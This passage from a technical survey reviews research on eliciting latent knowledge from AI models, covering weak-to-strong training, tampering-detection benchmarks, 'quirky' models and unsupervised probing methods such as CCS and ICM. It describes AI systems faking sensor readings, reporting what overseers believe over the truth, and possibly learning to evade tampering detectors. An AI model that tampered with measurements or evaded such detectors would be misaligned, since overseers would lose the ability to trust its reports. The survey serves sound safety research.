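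This doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues, whose own results show little effect from the confidence loss at roughly these model sizes.

EleutherAI also trained simple probes on the student's activations and used them in three ways: to answer the questions directly, to drop the tenth of the weak labels that the probe disagreed with most, and to replace all the weak labels. All three usually did worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI then tried having the trained student relabel its own data and training a fresh copy on the new labels, but this brought no consistent gain over two rounds. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds a student would settle on whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task, so it could settle on a human simulator.

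At least for chat preferences, there is now reason to doubt EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training might already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Anthropic's agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences with an equally small supervisor.

### Newer ways to avoid copying errors

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the cross-entropy. The reversed loss is

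$$-f \ln f_{\text{weak}} - (1-f)\ln(1-f_{\text{weak}})$$

If $f_{\text{weak}} = 0.5$, the reversed loss equals $\ln 2$ whatever the student outputs, so the label has no influence. Ordinary cross-entropy would pull the student towards 0.5. But if $f_{\text{weak}} = 0.9$, the reversed loss is lowest when the student outputs 1. The student can therefore use its own knowledge where the supervisor is unsure, but it learns the supervisor's confident mistakes with even more confidence.

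With GPT-2-series models on harmlessness data, the reversed loss consistently beat the ordinary one, while adding the confidence loss helped only slightly. The experiments used α = 0.2, which lets a student overrule its supervisor only when the supervisor is fairly unsure, so the confidence loss may be able to help more than these results suggest.

Another approach is to predict which labels are wrong and discard them. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this with a small network that uses the weak model's internal activations to predict whether each label is correct. The paper's title describes the result as "near-lossless". Researchers can't read a human supervisor's activations this way, and training the network requires examples with known answers. The network might learn to detect people's careless errors from other signals, such as hesitation, but someone fooled by convincing footage wouldn't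 show these signals.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors while training the student. The paper reports that ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the kind of data changes, and that the new method beats the alternatives by over 30% in such cases. Because the method works by giving more weight to the more accurate supervisors, it can't help where all of them make the same mistake. ARC raises a similar objection to requiring several reporters to agree, which it argues is no use unless some of them are already direct translators.

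*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) deals explicitly with systematic errors, such as an evaluator's weakness for flattery. During training, the model receives a description of the evaluator and learns to give answers that suit that evaluator. Since it can attribute the preference for flattery to that evaluator, it doesn't have to learn that flattery is good in general. In use, the model receives a description of an ideal evaluator instead, which should remove the real evaluator's errors.

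Several entrants in ARC's contest made a similar proposal to train a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, label each judgement with the evaluator's level, and then ask for a level far beyond any in the training data. ARC's counterexample is a model that learns how real evaluators at each level behave. The data include no evaluator who is never wrong, so the model may answer as the most careful real evaluator would, or treat the impossible level as a labelling mistake. To tell this failure apart from success, one would need questions that every evaluator in the training data gets wrong.

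## What do experiments built to resemble the original problem show?

To detect a human simulator, researchers need questions that they can answer correctly but the overseer gets wrong. The simplest way to get such questions is to set up the deception themselves. Several groups have done this, and the experiment closest to ELK's original puzzle also includes a diamond.

### A vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets. In all four, each example pairs a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are always right in the trusted set, but in the untrusted set they can all be positive even though the outcome never occurred, which makes the example a "fake positive". A language model learns to predict the measurements, so it corresponds to the predictor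 in ELK. The task is to turn this model into a detector of the real outcome without using any true labels from the untrusted set.

In the vault dataset, the text is a short Python program. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" acts on the vault, then a "robber" does, and the program prints three measurements: the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness, and the vault's description of its contents. A diamond scores 5 for both shine and hardness. In one simplified example, the protector fakes everything:

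| Step | Vault contents | Shine | Hardness | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | diamond | 5 | 5 | lists a diamond |
| Protector makes the shine check always return 5 | diamond | 5 (faked) | 5 | lists a diamond |
| Protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond | rock, diamond | 5 (faked) | 5 | lists a diamond |
| Protector makes the description always list a diamond | rock, diamond | 5 (faked) | 5 | lists a diamond (faked) |
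| Robber takes the last item | rock | 5 (faked) | 5 (from the rock) | lists a diamond (faked) |

On trusted programs, "Is the diamond there?" and "Are all three measurements positive?" always have the same answer. A reporter that learns to answer the second question is this benchmark's human simulator, since it reports whatever the sensors show. Answering that question is also very easy to learn, because the model has already learned to predict the measurements.

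The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are fake positives. Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Learning from failed tampering

Their most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, starts with programs whose measurements disagree. If the shine and the description are positive but the hardness is not, something has probably interfered with the sensors. The researchers freeze the measurement predictor and train a linear probe on its activations to distinguish these programs from trusted ones. They then apply the probe to programs where every measurement is positive, hoping that successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed tampering.

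The model predicts each measurement separately, and also predicts overall whether all of them will be positive. On untrusted examples where all the measurements are positive, exclusion fine-tuning updates only the separate predictions. Training therefore never rewards the overall prediction for a "yes" on a fake positive, and that prediction might come to depend on the model's representation of the diamond.

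In the vault experiment, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93 and exclusion fine-tuning reached 0.89. But the reasoning behind exclusion fine-tuning is doubtful, because leaving out all the untrusted all-positive examples gave 0.90. A "dirtiness" probe reached 0.91. It learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes look stranger.

Roger and colleagues compared these techniques with two baselines: fine-tuning on the trusted set alone and fine-tuning on all the measurements. They also trained a probe on true labels as a ceiling.

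| Dataset | Measurements | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code vault | Shine, hardness, description | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | 0.92 | Three probing techniques beat the baselines, but fall well short of a nearly perfect true-label probe |
| Edited texts | Whether the text has three properties | 0.84 | Two probes beat the baselines, but fall short of the true-label probe |
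| Programming problems | Test results | 0.77 | No technique clearly beats the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques come to the ceiling set by the true-label probe on the vault. Its discussion of the results describes every technique as well below that ceiling, but its summary of the datasets describes four as close to it.

An AUROC of 0.93 is good enough to filter out most of the fakes. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the probe's scores to choose a cutoff without using true labels. This cutoff let through only 3.8% of fake positives, but that rate is still high for a system that searches over plans. If a tenth of all plans were fakes, as in the untrusted training data, about 19 fakes would pass the filter in a search over 5,000 plans.

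It is also unclear how much the vault results depend on the model's knowledge. The techniques worked about as well on kinds of tampering held out of training, which is encouraging. But they also worked about as well when the researchers replaced the Python keywords with random letters, so the model may have relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on what it knew about code.

The test set also leaves out programs where someone tampered but the diamond stayed safe, so a detector of tampering can score as well as a detector of whether the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues accept this because either detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. ELK's direct translator, however, has to report whether the diamond itself is safe.

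One variant of the stories dataset is especially close to ELK's counterexamples. The researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the tampering probe stopped working. They think the probe learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence instead of whether there was tampering, which would make it another human simulator. Training a whole model to predict evidence of tampering, without first training it on the measurements, worked much better, and some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95.

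### Is tampering easier to detect than other errors?

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting measurement tampering is more tractable than weak supervision in general. A small model that labels science questions makes many kinds of ordinary mistakes, whereas an overseer with enough good sensors is wrong only when something has interfered with them. Such interference has two properties that a detector might use.

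Failed tampering can leave evidence. If a thief hacks only one of two cameras, their pictures will contradict each other. If an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, both pictures will show an empty pedestal.

The other property is that the measurements agree for different reasons in the two cases. A diamond in the vault causes all three positive readings, while the protector fakes them with three separate tricks. If the predictor's computation reflects this difference, a detector could flag cases where the usual cause is missing. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a similar hope of using only the fact that tampering is "weird", meaning it differs in kind from whatever normally produces good readings.

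In two of the four datasets, tampering doesn't leave clear evidence. For example, a buggy program can pass some tests and fail others without any tampering, so disagreement between tests is very weak evidence of tampering. The model might also predict each test result from the relevant lines of code without working out whether the whole program is correct, in which case there may be no knowledge to elicit. Roger and colleagues don't know whether their techniques failed on these datasets because the techniques are weak or because the datasets are unrealistic.

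They also have no definition of tampering precise enough to settle whether a given dataset has the right structure. A probe for evidence of tampering could fail to distinguish an AI that fakes the readings from one that successfully protects the sensors from tampering by someone else.

Commenters on the post warned that if developers penalize an AI whenever a detector finds tampering, the AI may learn to avoid detection. Some tampering is also hard to separate from good behaviour, since there is no sharp line between presenting results well and manipulating the person who rates them. One commenter expected the AI's best remaining strategy to have most of the effects of tampering while falling just outside the definition.

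The reply was that a detector reading the model's internals should improve as the model does, because a capable model will represent tampering as something clearly different from success. This may be true, but the experiments don't test it, because they use fixed datasets and give no model an incentive to evade the detector.

Another commenter thought that language models understand people well enough to recognise tampering and explain it when asked. According to the reply, asking could work even for quite powerful models, but if an AI were trained to design useful proteins, for example, people might not understand why the proteins work. In the benchmark, asking is enough for some of the datasets, since the "true" labels for the stories are GPT-4's answers to direct questions. Those datasets are hard because of the rules of the test, not because of any limit on what people can understand.

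### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies models that give wrong answers themselves, whereas in the vault the sensors give wrong readings. The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it calls 31 + 24 = 65 true and 31 + 24 = 55 false. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

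The reporter is a linear probe that reads the activations at one layer. In the main test, the probe is trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice's contexts only, and is then tested on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. A reporter that gives the right answer fits the training data as well as one that gives the answer the model is about to output, but in Bob's contexts the two give different answers.

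Mallen and colleagues adapted PGR to this test. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's own labels, which averaged 0.53 against the true labels. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on true labels in Alice's contexts, which was 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. When the probe didn't also have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, the best method recovered 89%.

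Probes on middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. A natural explanation is that the model computes the right answer first and then changes it for Bob. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as one on the best layer, which they could identify using only Alice's data.

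Results also varied widely around the average from task to task. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on sentiment and 40% on science questions. On two datasets, the models barely learned to behave differently for Bob, which made the ratio meaningless. Varying the wording of the prompts also lowered PGR. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the average over all the probing methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

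These are still some of the most encouraging results for ELK, because the probes had no labels from any context where the model gave Bob's answers. But the experiments don't include the reporter that is hardest to rule out, ELK's human simulator, which fits its training data. A reporter that always answered as Bob would fail on Alice's training data, because Bob gets easy questions wrong too. The researchers also fine-tuned every model on Alice's correct answers, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find.

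A developer could also try to detect when the model's answer can't be trusted, without extracting the right one. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged examples whose outputs were far from the usual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. EleutherAI later reported a figure close to 0.99 for datasets where the models had become strongly quirky. Detection was worse where the models hadn't learned Bob's errors well, so the detectors were probably responding to more than the name in the prompt.

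The method is less reliable than these averages suggest. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found that some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm.

### A human simulator that nobody planted

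Researchers introduced both the fake readings and Bob's errors. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) instead studied what reward models learn from ordinary training. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained reward models on one dataset in each pair, and tested them on the other.

Many of the results look excellent. For example, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers to Python problems judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. This accuracy does not by itself show that the model had learned the general idea of following instructions.

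More carefully designed tests suggest a different conclusion. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often rated the answer that would earn the money higher. They also gave higher ratings to answers that contained human misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones.

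Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable according to the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples, but picked the answer that followed the instruction on only 66%. It therefore predicted what internet text would contain better than it predicted which answer followed the instruction. They suggest that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

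This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to ELK's human simulator appearing on its own. It also fits the objection that "what humans think" could be more salient than "what is true". Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models did better on ordinary changes of subject, but on average no better on the tests designed to expose such failures.

The researchers collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and tried seven training methods. They measured how much each method improved on the simple rule, as a share of what the model could do after training on the target task:

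$$\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the source} - \text{accuracy of the simple rule}}{\text{accuracy after training on the target}}$$

A method that matched the target-trained model on every pair would score about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%. The best method classifies answers using the difference between the model's average activations on good and bad answers. It scored 12%, but was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs.

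Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on every task by imitating human judgements, so even a perfect score would leave part of ELK unaddressed.

### Two classifiers that always agree

All these experiments expose a bad reporter by testing it on questions where it disagrees with the truthful one, which requires knowing the correct answers. In 2024, interpretability researchers posed a problem in which no such answers are available. Two classifiers produce identical outputs on all the available data, but only one is doing the intended task, and the challenge is to work out which one by examining their internals.

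A simple experiment used a single classifier trained on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by learning either profession or gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62%. The challenge was to discover and fix this reliance on gender without using the balanced set.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. Of the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, they judged 55 to be related to gender. Switching those off raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the final layer on the original ambiguous data then raised it to 93%, as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data.

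The method worked without a single label that separated gender from profession, which is impressive, but someone had to recognise the gender features and know that they were irrelevant. One reader pointed out that the autoencoders were trained on general text, which includes female professors and male nurses, so the method may have had some indirect access to the missing cases. The reply was that a feature that responds to female pronouns would be easy to recognise anyway.

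The researchers expected the same approach to fail completely on ELK. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would respond to the same sentences, so a person couldn't tell them apart from examples. The researchers were more hopeful about tampering, where the bad classifier has to depend on something about the cameras even when nobody has touched them. A commenter suggested that a classifier whose answers depend on how clever the questioner seems would be a similar warning sign for ELK.

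### Models that keep secrets

More recent work studies models that have knowledge they don't state unprompted. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without using it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it. Methods that rely only on questioning the model and methods that read its internals both recovered the word.

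This is progress on extracting something a model has never stated, but it is easier than ELK because the model's hints describe the word, so a person playing the game could often guess it. A reporter that simulated such a player would also succeed. In the SmartVault, the human can't tell from the footage that the diamond is gone.

In *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reporter is an alternate personality trained within the model to reveal what the model knows, rather than a separate network trained to interpret its activations. One motivation is earlier evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can. Training the reporter within the model might make the knowledge easier to reach, but the new personality still has to learn from examples, and a personality that gives the answers people expect could presumably fit those examples too.

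*MechELK* (2026) tests an elicitation method on quirky models and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models trained on human text tend to answer with common falsehoods. Besides accuracy, it measures how often the method correctly detects hidden knowledge and how often it reports hidden knowledge that isn't there.

TruthfulQA is closer to ELK than Bob's arithmetic because its errors are ones that people really make. But well-informed people already know the answers, so a reporter could still answer correctly by imitating them. Clymer and colleagues suggest moving to tasks where models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. The text provides the correct answers for that task, and a reporter that only imitated human judgement would do visibly worse than the model it was reading.

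## If a model trained without labels beats human labels, has it stopped simulating humans?

A reporter trained on human answers may become a human simulator. One way to avoid this is to train it without human answers. Researchers have worked on such methods since 2022, and some newer ones do better than training on human labels. A model that beats human labels can't simply be copying the people who gave them, but it could still be simulating someone better informed, because it learned most of what it knows from text that people wrote.

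### Looking for something that behaves like truth

Collin Burns worked on elicitation without labels a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other things that a model represents to have this property, so searching for it might lead to the truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

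1. Answer every question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that a probe can't just detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No".

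The probe's loss on each question is

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes low confidence. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if both are 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for any bias towards "yes" or "no") and 83.7% for probes trained on true labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The CCS probe was evidently using something other than what the model was about to output.

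The loss doesn't determine which answer means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both interpretations and kept the more accurate one, which requires test labels and guarantees a score of at least 50%. A reviewer complained about this procedure in a comment on Burns's companion post to the paper, which sketches how CCS might help align future models. The reviewer also described CCS as a variant of "empirical, average-case" ELK and thought it worth studying, though probably not enough for the worst case.

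### A perfect score for any yes-or-no feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has little to do with truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, and a probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The loss is then

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

for both $h = 0$ and $h = 1$. The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters. It could also be whether a person would answer "yes", so a human simulator can achieve a perfect score too.

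The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to represent them, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and asked for each review's sentiment. CCS and two other unsupervised methods dropped to chance on sentiment, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly.

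They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and not the sentiment of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion about the text in question. It only contained examples of her classifying texts by topic, which she did correctly except for texts about companies, where she deliberately gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

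These results look like those of a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that when Alice's opinion is in the prompt, the probe might only be checking whether two words match, without representing anyone's beliefs. They also found that CCS agrees with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, more often than two unrelated methods would. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever is most prominent and that its consistency requirement has little effect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. That can remove a distraction like "Banana", but human opinion is much harder to separate from the truth because the two agree on most questions.

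In the companion post, Burns anticipated that CCS might find "what a human would say". Burns expected a model to represent only a few things that resemble truth, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting internet text well probably requires representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

Burns also suggested a way to choose between the candidates. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, "what a human would say" should be near 50–50, while the model's own belief should be confident. This would work when people know they can't answer the question, but not for the SmartVault, where the owner looks at faked footage and is 99.99% sure that the diamond is there.

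### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding property than consistency between a statement and its negation. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that each label is easy to guess from the others. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels. They regard this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor.

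Suppose $D$ is a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Its mutual predictability is

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

The model calculates each label's probability with the other labelled examples in its prompt. For four labels, the log probabilities sum to about −0.42 if each label has a probability of 0.9, and to about −2.04 if each has a probability of 0.6.

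Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore counts logical contradictions $I(D)$, such as two different answers to a math problem both labelled "true", and maximizes

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Wen, Ankner and colleagues start with α = 50, which gives contradictions very little weight. Raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 adds about 2.2 to the score, enough to outweigh a contradictory pair even if the formula counts it twice. Maximizing the score alone does leave many contradictions, so the search also removes them directly:

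1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls by $d$, accept the change anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search continues.

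Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that coherence alone can't identify the right labelling. Two of its four statements compare how harmless lying and honesty are, and the other two compare hacking a program's tests with writing correct code. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless is coherent, but so is the reverse. The pretrained model favours the sensible labelling because it has learned what people mean by "harmless".

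### Results against human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 models on four tasks.

| Task | ICM | True labels | Human comparison | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chat reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | | 65.5% | 53.0% |
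| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | 79.7% | 80.5% | about 60% | |

For chat replies, the human baseline is a model trained on crowd workers' labels. For bloggers, it is the accuracy of five people the researchers hired to guess, so this is the task on which the model clearly exceeds people. They did even worse on the training examples, at 53.8%, and putting their labels in the model's prompt didn't bring out its full ability.

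ICM's labels are also better for training than their accuracy alone would suggest. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues randomly changed labels to produce a set that was equally accurate but less coherent, models learned much less from it.

They also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels, then used that reward model to train a chat assistant. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as high on average as one trained with production-grade human labels. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code. Anthropic had reported a clearer win for an earlier assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was scored by a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model. Both assistants were scored by other Claude models, so a high score may partly reflect preferences that the assistant and the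 scoring model share.

The comparison also depends on how many human labels there are. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs did 6% better than one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs, but worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform training on human labels once models are broadly superhuman.

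"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tests ICM on a task it should fail, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. It can elicit only concepts that are already salient to the model, so people still have to describe the task and check that the model understands it as they intended.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

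*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM mattered. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which still shows the model what kind of answer to give, recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples.

The most useful parts were bootstrapping, where the model's predictions become the examples in its next prompt, and forcing the labels to be consistent. Together they recovered 83–100% of the gap without directly optimizing mutual predictability. The gap may also have been too large in the original results because the prompts ended in a stray space, after which a Llama model tends to predict a number.

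The TruthfulQA score has a more serious problem, because ICM's consistency rule for that dataset came from the answer key. The rule required answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For example, the answer key marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all wrong for the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, so the rule links them. A model that confidently rejects London then has to reject Saint Petersburg too, even if it couldn't have judged that answer on its own. ICM therefore used some label information to reach 90.9%.

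Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, although the original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same. On chat replies, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Someone without true labels wouldn't know when to stop. On bloggers, the labels peaked at about 65%, but the simpler methods did as well as true labels when the labels were given as examples in the model's prompt. The model already scored about 75% on this task with no examples, so there was little left to elicit.

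With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on true labels gained roughly ten points, while the unsupervised methods gained much less or nothing. The researchers didn't test ICM itself at this size. They think larger training runs teach the model something new, in which case the difference isn't a failure of elicitation.

### Coherence and popular belief

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM, bootstrapping and debate work. It defines coherence by the joint probability of a model's behaviours, and shows that maximizing coherence amounts to preferring the behaviours with the shortest description, where the pretrained model's probabilities determine the length. For example, a set of answers with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits to describe, and one with a probability of 1 in a million takes about 20.

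This shows the difficulty for ELK. Suppose people hold a false but well-developed view of some subject, and the pretraining text repeats it constantly. Their answers to 20 related questions might take 10 bits to encode, while the true answers might take 20 bits. Maximizing coherence would then select the popular answers, even if the model has what it needs to work out the true ones.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) show that people's opinions can be coherent enough for ICM to find. They told the model whose views to represent, such as a country's or an American political party's, and let ICM label survey questions accordingly. Models given these labels in their prompt predicted the countries' answers to other questions with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when given real survey answers. For political affiliation, the figures were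 81.9% and 81.0%. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, accuracy was about eight points lower in both cases.

These models are human simulators by design, and ICM produced them as readily as it produces models that check math. Its score does not distinguish "true" from "true according to Democrats". The prompt has to make that distinction, and it worked less well for some groups. For political independents and Nigerians, for example, ICM gave no significant gain over prompting without examples. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report that ICM also beats pretrained and chatbot baselines on moral judgements, another area where accurately predicting what people think is likely to score well.

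Mahbub and colleagues asked for human opinions and got them. It is more worrying that methods can return something other than the truth when the prompt asks for the truth, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used political statements with unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, almost every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy.

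They also changed math problems so that a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when extra punctuation was added and less than two when the tense was changed, so the loss seems to depend on how salient the distraction is.

Canavan and colleagues tested two other difficulties. In the first, at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, as one would expect when looking for rare attacks. Methods trained on this set recognised malicious commands poorly, with an AUROC of 0.75 at best. The second mixed math problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the math. This is a problem for Burns's 50–50 test, which relies on confidence to show whether an answer reflects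 knowledge.

Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding labelled easy questions, helped only sometimes. The study used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM, which takes more compute, and didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. ICM itself could do better, although it's hard to see why it would avoid the same failure. In real use, there would be no true labels to compare against, so the failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

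### Who might the model still be simulating?

A model that beats a set of human labels can't be reproducing them exactly. If people judge 60% of bloggers correctly and the model judges 80% correctly, the model must disagree with them on at least a fifth of the questions. It could still repeat up to half of their mistakes, since it gets 20% of the questions wrong and they get 40% wrong. For chat replies the margin is only 2.5 points, so the model might disagree with people on as few as 2.5% of the questions.

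Every task in ICM's main results also leaves room for a better-informed human simulator:

| Task | Whom could the model imitate and still score well? |
|---|---|
| School math | Anyone who can do school math carefully |
| TruthfulQA | A well-informed sceptic |
| Chat replies | The average rater, without individual slips |
| Bloggers | The bloggers, who know their own gender |

The chat result is the weakest evidence of the four. Its "true" answer is the majority vote of four people, while the training labels the model beat came from one person each. A model that perfectly predicted the majority's taste, including any bias most raters share, would easily beat the individual labels, but it would still be simulating humans, and doing so better than a model trained on those labels.

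On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes on one model became more accurate when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who researches each answer carefully and avoids common myths. Giving the instructions without the professor produced a similar improvement, so the character may not matter. In a comment on ICM's announcement, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, someone who had tried to replicate the method described asking the system to explain its TruthfulQA labels. It described one group as scientifically supported or carefully qualified statements and the other as myths and exaggerations. A model could sort many of the answers this way by recognising how sceptics write.

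The blogger task is harder to dismiss, because its answers are facts about the bloggers that the hired annotators didn't know. But the pretraining text includes writing by many people who discuss their lives and mention whether they are men or women. A model that predicts such text well will learn which writing styles are more common among men and which among women, so it can outperform any single reader by drawing on what millions of writers said about themselves. A human still knows each answer, whereas no human knows when the SmartVault's camera has been corrupted through some property of transistors that nobody understands.

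Another commenter on the announcement, who sees both ICM and CCS as attempts at an average-case form of ELK, wanted tests in which the AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else. To distinguish a truthful model from a simulator of even the best-informed people, the tests would need questions where the model knows better than every human source and the popular answer is wrong but fits well with people's other beliefs. If the popular answer fit poorly, a coherence method might find the truth only because the false answer was less coherent.

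Questions that all human sources get wrong would have little effect on average accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and all human sources are wrong on 20 of them. A perfect simulator of the best human sources would score 98%, and a perfectly truthful model would score 100%. Labels from crowd workers might be 70% accurate, so both models would beat them by a wide margin. The two models would differ only on the 20 questions, which the simulator would get wrong and the truthful model would get right.

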